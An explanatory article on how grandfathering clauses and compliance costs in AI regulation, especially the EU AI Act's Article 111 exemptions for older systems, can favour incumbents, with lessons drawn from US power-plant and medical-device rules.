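# Grandfathering and Incumbency Effects in AI Regulation

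## What are grandfathering and incumbency effects?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have to decide how to treat systems and companies that already exist. Grandfathering means exempting products or activities that existed before a rule took effect, either permanently or temporarily. An incumbency effect is any advantage that a rule gives established firms (incumbents) over firms trying to enter the market (entrants). Grandfathering is one source of such an advantage. Compliance costs are another, since a company with thousands of staff can usually absorb a new legal duty more easily than a company with ten. The term applies whether or not legislators intended the advantage. Regulation made or applied for the benefit of an industry, or part of it, instead of the public is usually called regulatory capture.

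Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, discussed how compliance costs can favor incumbents when he testified before two Senate committees on 10 April 2018. The hearing was about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of some 87 million Facebook users. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska told him that "regulations can also cement the dominant power". Sullivan cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which he thought was meant to restrain the big banks but ended up keeping the small ones down. Zuckerberg agreed that legislators should take care not to lock in the companies that are currently winning. According to the official Senate record, he added that a company of Facebook's size "inherently just has the resources" to follow extra rules, while compliance "might just be harder for a smaller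 company getting started". He told a House committee much the same the next day.

Nick Gillespie, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2026, treats the remark as an admission that any regulation Zuckerberg was ready to help with would almost certainly benefit big players. The transcript supports a milder reading, since Sullivan had raised the danger himself and Zuckerberg hedged his answer and gave no figures. By telling senators that regulating his company would protect it, Zuckerberg was also giving them a reason not to regulate it. His claim about costs is still plausible, and simple arithmetic can show how it works.

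### What a fixed cost does to small and large firms

A rule can treat firms unequally in three ways: by size, by date, and by form of release. It does so by date when it exempts older systems but not newer ones, and by form of release when it requires things that developers cannot do if they give their models away for download.

The size effect comes from fixed compliance costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. Preparing a technical file on a piece of hiring software takes about the same work whether the software has ten customers or ten thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that this work costs 100,000 euros a year. A firm with annual revenue of 1 million euros would spend 10% of it on compliance, while a firm with 1 billion would spend 0.01%. If both firms would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the rule would eliminate the small firm's profit and reduce the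 large firm's by 0.1%.

In practice, some costs grow with sales. If a rule requires a human to check every automated decision, and the checking costs 1% of revenue, both firms pay 1% and size gives no advantage. Other costs are fixed per product rather than per company. If the billion-euro firm sells a hundred regulated products, it pays 10 million euros, or 1% of its revenue, and its advantage over the one-product firm shrinks from a thousandfold to tenfold. Where a law requires the work before the first sale, an entrant has to pay for it before earning any revenue.

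European legislators accept that the effect is real. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's main AI law, weakened a duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand AI, partly because data showed that the duty weighed most on smaller enterprises. It also extended several reliefs for small and medium-sized companies to firms that have just outgrown that category, on the ground that those firms face similar administrative burdens.

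### How the EU AI Act sorts systems and models

The EU AI Act contains examples of both the date and release effects. It entered into force in August 2024 and took its present form with the amendments of July 2026. Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated since, describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities.

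AI systems fall into four levels of risk. Nine practices, such as social scoring, are banned. High-risk systems are either those in a listed sensitive use (sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, marking exams, examining visa applications) or safety components of regulated products, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must assess and reduce risks, use good data, keep logs, write detailed documentation and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and image generators have lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or its output. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, has no new duties, and the European Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU in this group. The high-risk duties do not take effect until December 2027, so no firm has yet had to bear their full cost.

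General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act has a separate chapter for them, which sets documentation and copyright duties, with further duties for the most capable models.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the two roles that determine who must do all this. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses a system professionally. A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that runs the tool is a deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it on its customers is both.

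### Exemption by date

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before its high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For some systems the exemption is temporary. For example, AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems must comply by 31 December 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

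Suppose two companies each earn 10 million euros a year from CV-sorting software. One launched its product before the duties began and has not changed the design since. The other launched a month after they began. If compliance costs 100,000 euros a year, the later firm pays 1% of its revenue and the earlier one pays nothing. The firms are the same size, so size does not explain the difference. The earlier firm can also keep selling new copies to new customers as long as the design stays the same, because the European Union applied the exemption to a system's type and model rather than to each copy.

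Relative to revenue, an exemption of this kind is worth far more to a small incumbent, which saves 10%, than to a billion-euro one, which saves 0.01%. Competition is lopsided when a start-up with a new product faces a large firm with an old one, because the start-up spends a tenth of its revenue on compliance and the large firm spends nothing. When a large firm enters a market in which a small firm holds an exempt product, the cost to the large firm is negligible relative to its revenue. Incumbents are the firms that arrived earlier, and though they are often large, an exemption by date does not depend on size.

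The exemption also discourages the earlier firm from making major improvements to its product, because doing so would end the exemption. Regulators of other industries faced this problem long before AI.

Some older systems may also fall outside the Act because they don't meet its definition of an "AI system", which depends on whether a machine infers from its input how to produce an output. Banks, employers and public offices use scoring formulas and sorting rules that may or may not qualify. A legacy algorithmic system is a scoring, sorting or decision system in use before AI rules applied, whether or not the law counts it as AI.

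### Duties that an open developer cannot perform

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets customers use the model through a website or a paid connection, so it can watch for abuse, close accounts, or replace the model. An open developer can't do these things once someone else has a copy. A duty to monitor misuse or withdraw a faulty model is therefore routine for a closed developer and nearly impossible for an open one, regardless of the open developer's size or when it released the model.

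The European Union's 2026 amendments, for example, ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Measures that might count as safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts, and detecting abuse. A developer who releases a model openly can do the first two before release, but users who run the model on their own computers can remove a prompt filter. The amendments address this difficulty by asking for corrective measures only as far as they are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they give open-source releases as an example.

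The EU also exempts some open-source developers from certain duties. The European Commission notes that providers of general-purpose models must document certain information unless they qualify for an open-source exemption. Slaughter and May describe a similar exemption for systems under free and open-source licences, which does not apply if the system is banned, high-risk or subject to the transparency duties. An open developer in Europe can therefore have fewer formal duties than a closed rival and still find one of the remaining duties much harder to meet.

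### Rules that bind only the largest

The effects described so far favor firms that are large, early or closed, but legislators can also write rules that do the opposite. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* explains that, under the AI Act, general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk face limited requirements, such as transparency, while those that do pose it must meet stricter ones. The legal definition ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model is far from meeting that definition.

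Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers often use a compute threshold as a proxy. Duties apply above a set amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer). Training runs of that size are expensive, so the developers above the threshold tend to be the richest. This reverses Zuckerberg's point, because incumbents pay to comply and most entrants do not.

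The companies with the most capable models are not always the largest, though. A young company with one very powerful model falls under the strict rules, while an industrial group a hundred times its size with modest models does not. And a challenger that trains its first model above the threshold must take on all the duties at once, while its established rivals already have the staff to handle them.

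### Safety and the main positions

Unequal rules affect safety partly by changing what firms compete on. In safety competition, developers gain customers, staff or legal standing by being safer, rather than racing by cutting safety. A rule that exempts one of the two sellers of CV-sorting software could encourage or discourage this kind of competition. If employers ask to see bias tests and documentation, the later firm has them ready, and the 1% of revenue it spent gives it a selling point that the exempt firm lacks. If employers look only at price, the exemption favours the product that did not have to be tested. Legal standing can also be an incentive. Under the Act, systems that conform to official European standards are presumed to comply with the matching duties, which is useful to any firm that fears a fine. According to the European Parliament note, only one such standard for high-risk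 AI had appeared by October 2026.

People who write about AI regulation disagree over which of these effects to worry about. Critics such as Gillespie think that rules entrench incumbents because compliance costs reduce the number of challengers, which hurts consumers. They are also suspicious of dominant companies that call for regulation of their own industry. How far this criticism applies to AI depends on whether the costly duties cover small firms. Supporters of threshold rules say that they mostly should not, and that the rules are meant to burden the largest developers, who build the most dangerous models and can afford the precautions. Their case depends on legislators setting the threshold at the right level and adjusting it as training gets cheaper.

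A different complaint is that AI law leaves old systems unregulated, whatever the size of the firm behind them. If a scoring system wrongly refuses someone a loan, the harm is the same whether the system went into service before or after the cut-off date. On this view, these old systems are the real gap in the law, and neither relief for start-ups nor stricter duties for the biggest laboratories would help close it.

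## What happened when older products were exempted in other fields?

Exemptions based on date are much older than AI law. American rules on car safety, building design, drinking water and workplace hazards all contain them. Economists have studied their effects since around 1980, mostly in air pollution regulation.

### Why legislators exempt what already exists

Defenders of grandfathering usually begin by arguing that it is fair, because a company that builds a factory relies on the rules in force at the time, and a government that changes them afterwards penalises it for having obeyed the law. They also argue that pollution equipment costs more to add to an old power plant than to include in a new one. An engineer can design a new plant around the equipment, whereas the owner of an old one may have to rebuild part of the site to fit it in.

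Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the cost argument succeeds in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008). In one example, a $1,000 precaution lowers the risk of a $500,000 accident from 10% to 8%. That reduces expected harm by $10,000, so a firm with no precaution in place should take it. A second firm already owns an older device that lowers the risk to 8.1%. Switching would also cost that firm $1,000 but would reduce expected harm by only $500. Society is better off if the law requires the new device for the first firm and exempts the second. Shavell limits the argument to durable precautions, such as equipment, building design or staff training. It does not cover repeated effort, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, because last year's inspections do not make this year's cheaper.

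Politics also matters, perhaps more than either argument. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005), by the environmental economist Robert Stavins, reviews research on rules that are stricter for newer things. Existing firms gain from strict standards that apply only to newcomers, since these raise the cost of entering the market. Legislators can put the burden on factories that haven't been built yet and so have no workers to vote against it. Owners of existing products can also organise. In the 1960s, Californian motorists defeated a plan to make them fit pollution controls to cars they already owned, while future buyers had no reason to organise.

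Congress regulated existing factories as well as new ones in the Clean Water Act of 1972, only two years after it had exempted existing power plants from national limits on air pollution. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke of New York University cite this in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, to dispute some people's conclusion that laws can't pass without such exemptions. They add that the power plant exemption didn't permanently end the opposition, because owners of old plants continued lobbying to keep and widen it.

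### Kaplow's case against protecting firms from legal change

Louis Kaplow criticized the fairness argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that the risk of a new law is like other business risks, and that governments should normally leave firms to deal with it themselves.

He restated the argument in *Transition Policy* (2003) with a comparison to floods. If the government compensates everyone whose house floods, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the gains in dry years and pass on the losses in wet ones. Exemptions have the same effect on investment in products that may turn out to be harmful. Suppose a chemical factory costs 100 to build and will earn 115 if the chemical stays legal but 20 if the government bans it. If the chance of a ban is 20%, the expected return is 96 (80% of 115 plus 20% of 20), so a firm that bears the risk will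 not build. A firm that expects an exemption will earn 115 either way, so it builds a factory that would otherwise be a bad investment.

Kaplow thinks the argument that firms relied on existing law is circular. Whether a firm can reasonably expect an exemption depends on whether governments grant them, so firms' expectations can't settle what governments ought to do. He also thinks an exemption is a worse form of relief than cash, at least when the product is harmful, because an exempt firm keeps making the product while a compensated firm stops. Because the ban keeps out new competitors, this incumbency effect may even leave the exempt firm better off than if the law had never changed.

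Kaplow's argument assumes that the new law is a good one, and he acknowledges that relief from a bad law does some good. Shavell has a different objection. He accepts Kaplow's reasoning where firms pay for whatever harm they cause, because a firm then considers its old equipment when deciding whether to replace it. Most regulation instead requires firms to meet a particular standard, so the regulator has to take their old equipment into account. Shavell seems right about this, so some exemptions are justified. But he too considers the exemption for American power plants defective, mainly because it lasted so long and let owners substantially rebuild their plants without losing it.

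### The old-plant effect

The economist Howard Gruenspecht showed in 1982 that a stricter rule for new products could temporarily increase pollution. Economists call this the old-plant effect.

Suppose an old power plant produces a unit of electricity for 50 and emits 10 units of pollution. A new plant produces it for 45, including construction costs, and emits 6. Without regulation, the owner replaces the old plant and emissions fall to 6. If the government requires new plants to install equipment that cuts their emissions to 2 but raises their cost to 55, the owner keeps the old plant, which still costs 50, and emissions stay at 10.

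| Rule | Cost of old plant | Cost of new plant | Owner's choice | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 | New plant | 6 |
| New plants only | 50 | 55 | Old plant | 10 |
| Both plants (if refitting the old one raises its cost to 65) | 65 | 55 | New plant | 2 |

A weaker rule for new plants would have reduced emissions more here. If it had cut their emissions only to 4 and raised their cost only to 48, the owner would have replaced the old plant and emissions would have been 4. With the limit at 2, the owner keeps the old plant and emissions are 10.

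The extra pollution can be temporary, because old plants cost more to run as they wear out. If the old plant's cost rises by 1 each year, it reaches 55 in the sixth year, and the owner then builds a new plant that emits 2. Compared with no rule, the rule adds 4 units of pollution a year for the first five years and cuts 4 a year after that. After ten years, total pollution is the same as it would have been without the rule.

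Stavins gives the general version. A firm buys a machine if its earnings over its working life T cover its price M:

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

In a competitive market, firms keep a machine until its yearly maintenance cost rises to equal the net revenue it earns before maintenance. A rule that covers only new machines raises their price. Firms buy fewer of them until scarcity pushes net revenue high enough to cover the higher price. Old machines earn the higher revenue too, so their owners keep them longer. Pollution rises only if the new machines would have been cleaner than the old ones even without the rule, which Stavins thinks is typical.

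Gruenspecht tested the idea on cars. American emission standards for the 1981 model year made new cars more expensive, which pushed up the price of used cars and gave people a reason to repair old ones instead of scrapping them. He estimated how strongly sales and scrapping respond to prices, and calculated that the standards cut new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Stavins reports that over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower than expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower. The increase in emissions was small and temporary, but cars wear out faster than power plants.

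### The American power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new power plants and left existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a permit and strict pollution controls before anyone builds a large new source of pollution or substantially modifies an old one. For coal plants this meant installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. The government estimated that a scrubber for a small, 100-megawatt boiler would cost $25 million to $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run.

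Congress expected the exemption to end in practice as old plants closed, because people thought coal plants lasted about 30 years. In 1977, Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the roughly 200 plants already over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that over 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

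Exempt plants might have reached old age simply because coal plants last longer than anyone thought. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) therefore compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to comply, allowing for age, size, location, local demand and the other sulfur rules that applied to each boiler. They had to assemble a new dataset of state rules, because many states restricted sulfur from old plants too. In the published version of their study, they found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to about 1.6%. If those rates held steady for 20 years, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be in service, compared with 44 of every 100 without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days, since they had no scrubber to pay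 for each time they ran.

The paper estimates the resulting harm from sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion, so the effects on retirement and running hours deserve more confidence than any dollar figure. Earlier studies found effects in the same direction. Among those Stavins reviewed, one found that environmental regulation had raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, and another found that exemptions had kept chemical plants in business that would otherwise have been unprofitable.

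Whether the exemption increased pollution depends on what it is compared with. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) models how owners decide whether to scrap a boiler, fit a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, using data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt. The model implies that if Congress had ended the exemption that year, so that the law covered every boiler, emissions in 1995 would have been 60% lower.

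Heutel found that stricter rules for new plants alone reduced investment in new boilers, but did not find that they made pollution worse, which is the theory's more striking claim. The boilers that owners chose not to build were disproportionately coal-fired, and the remaining investment went to oil and gas, which emit less sulfur. The two-plant example leaves out this possibility because it gives the owner only one kind of new plant to choose. The study that found plants were older between 1969 and 1983 also found mostly no significant effect on emissions.

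New Source Review also burdened some entrants that were already clean. Stavins describes modern gas turbines that produce both electricity and useful heat. The rules required extra controls on them that, by one estimate, cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, at least 25 times the cost of the same reduction at existing plants.

### What counts as a modification?

An exemption for old plants would never end if owners could replace every part without losing it. Congress therefore ended the exemption for any plant whose owner modified it in a way that increased emissions, though regulators allowed routine maintenance. Much of the later history of New Source Review consists of arguments over whether work counted as maintenance or modification. The EU AI Act's "significant change" test is the same kind of rule as the one Congress wrote for modified plants.

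The power company Duke Energy is the best-known case. By the late 1980s some of its exempt plants had deteriorated so far that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of their boilers, at several times the original cost of the generating units. The government brought a series of enforcement cases against power companies from 1999, and Duke's reached the Supreme Court. Rabinowitsh (2008) remarks in *Bringing New Source Review Back* that the Court had become the final arbiter of clean air policy, though it is not supposed to be.

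The case was about how to measure an increase in emissions. A worn-out plant might emit one ton an hour and be able to run for only 4,000 hours a year. If an overhaul lets it run for 6,000 hours at the same hourly rate, its annual emissions can rise by half. The lower court had accepted that only a higher hourly rate counted as an increase. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected that reading, which would have let owners extend the lives of their plants almost indefinitely.

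Because the measure is annual, making a plant more efficient can trigger New Source Review. A plant that burns less coal for each unit of electricity is cheaper to run, so the company may use it more. Its projected emissions then rise and the rule applies, even if the change reduces pollution across the region by displacing dirtier plants. Stavins concludes that the rule discouraged useful improvements and even ordinary upkeep, because owners could not be sure which repairs would end the exemption. There is some evidence for this. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that owners invested less in vulnerable plants once the government began to enforce the rule more strictly, but found no discernible effect on emissions.

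From 2002, the George W. Bush administration widened the range of changes that owners could make to a plant without losing its exemption, arguing that they would modernise if they did not fear losing it. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that this encouraged some modernisation but object that it discouraged other modernisation, since an owner who can keep patching up an exempt plant has less reason to replace it. A strict definition of "modification" discourages small improvements and a loose one discourages replacement, so no definition avoids both problems while the exemption remains.

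The dispute has lasted nearly fifty years. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *New Source Review*, the Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2017 that it would stop questioning companies' own forecasts of their emissions, dropped that policy in 2022 and restored it in September 2025. In February 2026 a federal court in Michigan ordered the energy company DTE and three subsidiaries to pay $100 million over a coke plant that had increased its sulfur dioxide pollution without the required permits.

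### Medical devices

When Congress introduced safety review for medical devices in 1976, it let those already on the market stay there. It also added section 510(k) to the federal food and drug law. Under that section, a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. That earlier device may have reached the market by the same route, so a chain of comparisons can stretch back to a product from before 1976.

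The Supreme Court explained in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) that the 510(k) route was meant to stop makers of the exempt devices from monopolising the market while their rivals waited for full approval. It noted that a full review took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average, compared with about 20 for a 510(k) review.

Congress foresaw the incumbency effect and largely removed it for imitators by extending the lower standard to them, though nobody had necessarily shown that the original device was safe. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared on the basis of similarity to earlier devices, after surgeons had to replace it in an unusually high share of patients. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded a year later that a test of similarity could not serve as a test of safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept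 it. The test also favours familiar designs, because a firm with a new kind of device has no predecessor to compare it with.

The European Union gave older medical devices a temporary exemption. When its Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, manufacturers could keep selling devices certified under the older directives until May 2024 at the latest, provided they did not significantly change the design or intended purpose. But the private organisations that certify devices, called notified bodies, had too little capacity, and many manufacturers were not ready. In March 2023, EU legislators, fearing shortages in hospitals, extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The extension applied only if the manufacturer applied for new certification by May 2024.

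Small manufacturers had particular trouble getting certified, because certification is largely a fixed cost and notified bodies with full order books had little reason to take on small clients. In 2022 the EU's coordination group for medical devices urged notified bodies to set aside capacity for small firms and first-time applicants. The extension gave small firms with an older device several more years to sell it while they looked for a notified body. It did much less for a start-up with a new device, which had needed a certificate under the new rules since 2021 and was waiting for the same notified bodies.

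### When exemptions did little harm, and what end dates achieved

Some exemptions seem to have changed very little. A study of commercial printing and paint manufacturing cited by Heutel found no significant difference in the age of equipment between states that exempted existing plants and states that did not. The 2022 draft by Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption for power plants distorted decisions less where state sulfur rules were strict, presumably because exempt plants there also faced costs. Stavins expects the most harm where products last a long time, new ones are much cleaner than old ones, and old ones get dirtier as they age. By these measures, coal plants were among the worst candidates for an open-ended exemption.

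An end date on an exemption limits the harm even in a bad case. In the earlier example, the old plant kept running for five years, and total pollution took ten years to break even. If the exemption had ended after three years, the owner would have switched to the new plant then, and total pollution would have broken even after six years.

The Clean Water Act is the main evidence that this works in practice. It gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lax standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. Revesz and Lienke credit these standards with eliminating the vast majority of water pollution from factories and other fixed outlets. They suggest Congress could have done something similar for air by exempting each power plant only for its first 30 years.

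Adding an end date to an exemption later is harder than including one from the start. The Yale Law Journal article *Billboards and Big Utilities* describes a bill that Senator Patrick Leahy introduced in 1998, which would have required existing power plants to meet New Source Review standards within ten years. Congress did not pass it. By then the owners had spent two decades investing in plants whose value depended partly on the exemption.

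Congress had more success when it compensated existing plants without exempting them. In 1990 it capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and required plants of every age to hold a permit for each ton they emitted. Existing plants received many of their permits free, in proportion to the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987, and their owners kept receiving them even after closing a plant. Bialek and colleagues point out that the free permits therefore probably did not affect when owners retired boilers. An owner who closed an old plant could sell its permits, but closing a plant exempt from New Source Review meant losing the exemption.

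## Which existing AI systems does the EU AI Act exempt, and for how long?

Article 111 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for four groups of older systems and models. A fifth group, high-risk systems for private customers, stays exempt until the design changes significantly. The article thus combines the approach of US water law, which gave existing factories a deadline, with that of US air law, which gave existing power plants none.

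The table follows the wording in force since July 2026, which readers can compare with the original in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

| Group | Counts as older if on the market before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| AI components of the EU's border, visa and policing databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
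| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| Any of these high-risk systems, if intended for public authorities | Same two dates | 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate images, audio, video or text (marking duty only) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

None of these exemptions covers the practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring or software that detects employees' emotions at work. Those bans apply regardless of when a system went on sale, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm. In 2026, legislators added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These took effect on 2 December 2026, and according to the law firm Cooley (2026), they also apply to systems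 already on the market. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to exempt systems.

### Databases and public authorities

Article 111(1) gives AI components of the EU's large shared databases until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act if they were in service before 2 August 2027. *Annex X* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the laws establishing these databases, starting with those for the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up wanted people and stolen property. Until the 2030 deadline, officials who evaluate a database must take the Act's requirements into account.

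Legislators did not change this cut-off in 2026 when they moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027. A component that enters service in October 2027 therefore misses the cut-off for the first paragraph. On a literal reading, it falls under the rule for public authorities instead and must comply by 2 August 2030, five months before older components must.

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not anyone changes them. The Commission's FAQ gives 31 December 2030, which is the date for the databases. Public-authority systems include software for police forces, immigration offices and welfare agencies, so the exemption is temporary for many of the uses in which mistakes do people the most harm. Legislators gave public accountability as the reason for the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Recital 177*.

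From August 2030, the Act can cover a piece of software when a public authority uses it but not when a private company does. Suppose a town council and a supermarket both bought the same CV-sorting tool in 2027. An applicant whom the council rejects in 2031 can ask it to explain the tool's role in the decision, because the Act gives that right to people affected by high-risk systems, but an applicant whom the supermarket rejects has no such right under the Act. The public-sector deadline could also end some private exemptions, because a provider with both kinds of customer might upgrade the whole product to avoid maintaining two versions.

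### High-risk systems in private use

Article 111(2) sets no deadline for anyone else. Apart from the bans, the Act applies to operators of an older high-risk system only if the system's design changes significantly after the cut-off date. "Operators" includes deployers as well as providers, so an employer that uses an exempt tool doesn't have to appoint someone to oversee it or tell applicants that it is in use.

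Legislators gave three reasons for the exemption: legal certainty, time for firms to adapt, and continuity for customers who already rely on a system. Kaplow's objection to protecting firms from legal change applies to the first and third. The second supports setting a deadline, as legislators did for every other group in the article.

In 2026 the European Union also settled when an AI system counts as being on the market before the cut-off date. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit or put one into service before that date can keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties or certification, as long as the design is unchanged. EU product law normally treats each item separately, so items sold before a new rule begins are exempt but later ones must comply, even if they are the same model.

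This rule suits physical products, which have model names and serial numbers, but it is harder to apply to software. A provider might release forty versions of a hiring tool in a year, and neither the article nor the recital defines when a new version becomes a new model.

The wording on changes is also loose. Recital 39 first makes the exemption depend on a design that "remains unchanged", then provides that a "significant change" ends it. Cooley combines the two as "materially unchanged", which seems right, since otherwise correcting a typo in a menu would bring the whole product under the Act.

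The Act is less clear about whether a change of purpose ends the exemption. Recital 177 mentions significant changes in a system's design or intended purpose, but the article mentions only design. If an employer starts using an exempt CV-sorting tool to choose staff for promotion, the tool's purpose changes but its design may not. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but can't add to it, so the employer could argue that the tool is still exempt.

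### How the postponement widened the exemption

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reason was that the official standards showing firms how to comply weren't ready. According to the European Parliament, the two European standards bodies had missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. Critics also blame industry lobbying.

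Postponing the duties also enlarged the exempt group, because the amended Article 111 ties the exemption's cut-off to the date the Act's high-risk chapter applies. Parts of that chapter apply on different dates, and lawyers use the date for the relevant type of system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, gives 2 December 2027 for hiring software.

The original article set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026. The current text postpones both the duties and the cut-off by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring. For products, it postpones the duties by one year and the cut-off by two. A company that launched AI for a surgical robot in January 2027 would have missed the original cut-off and had to comply that August, but its system is exempt under the current text.

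The original treatment of products shows that legislators could have delayed the duties without widening the exemption. They could have kept the cut-off at August 2026 and given everything launched afterwards until December 2027 to comply. The drawback is that a firm launching a tool in late 2026 would have had to build it without standards and perhaps rebuild it a year later. Products would have faced the same problem under the original Act.

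In January 2026, before the law passed, the EDPB, a board of national data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, wrote in a joint opinion that a later cut-off would let more systems count as "legacy" systems. They noted that they had opposed exempting older systems as early as 2021. They also asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some high-risk duties, such as transparency, but legislators postponed nearly all the high-risk duties together.

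The two authorities had more success with another complaint. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on its own decision about whether standards and guidance were ready, and the authorities doubted that firms could plan around a movable date. Legislators set fixed dates instead, so providers now know when the exemption closes.

### Two identical hiring tools

Suppose two firms sell identical software that ranks job applicants. One launches in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. For illustration, assume the first assessment and its documentation cost 200,000 euros, updating them costs 50,000 a year, and extending them to a new feature costs 60,000.

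The January firm must finish its assessment before the first sale. Providers of hiring software do this themselves, without an outside certifier. The firm must also meet the Act's other high-risk duties and register the tool in an EU database. The November firm has none of these duties. In June 2028 a retailer compares the two tools and chooses the November firm's, perhaps because it is cheaper. The retailer's copy is exempt even though it signs the contract six months after the rules began, because the November firm sold its first copy before they took effect.

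In early 2029 both firms consider adding a feature that scores video interviews. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), discusses a similar case. A retailer adds video analysis to a tool that screens job applications, and starts using the tool to assess existing staff with their performance and attendance records. CERRE thinks such changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which in recital 177 means the same as a significant change.

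If video scoring alone is enough, the redesign ends the November firm's exemption, and the firm must assess the whole product for the first time. The January firm also needs a new assessment, but under the EU's general guide to product rules, it can reuse tests and documents for the parts the change doesn't affect.

| Compliance cost (euros) | November firm | January firm |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0 | 200,000 |
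| Upkeep in 2028 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Video feature in 2029 | 260,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 260,000 | 310,000 |

If both firms add the feature, the exemption has saved the November firm only 50,000 euros and let it pay the rest later. But the November firm may not add the feature. If the feature would bring in 150,000 euros of extra profit before compliance costs, the January firm gains 90,000 by adding it. The November firm would lose 110,000 and take on 50,000 a year in upkeep, so it keeps the old design, which is the old-plant effect in software.

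The exemption can also discourage changes that would make a tool fairer. CERRE suggests that a change should count as substantial if it significantly affects accuracy or bias, and doesn't distinguish between improvements and deteriorations. A provider that rebuilt an exempt tool because it ranked women too low could therefore lose the exemption. Discrimination law would still give the provider and its customers a reason to act, but the exemption gives the provider a reason to prefer the smallest possible fix.

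### Is it worth launching early?

Several critics expect firms to launch AI systems early. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, said in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that the timetable rewards early launches, especially of the riskiest systems, because those have the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said hiring software, for example, could stay outside it indefinitely. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory said firms might race to market before late 2027.

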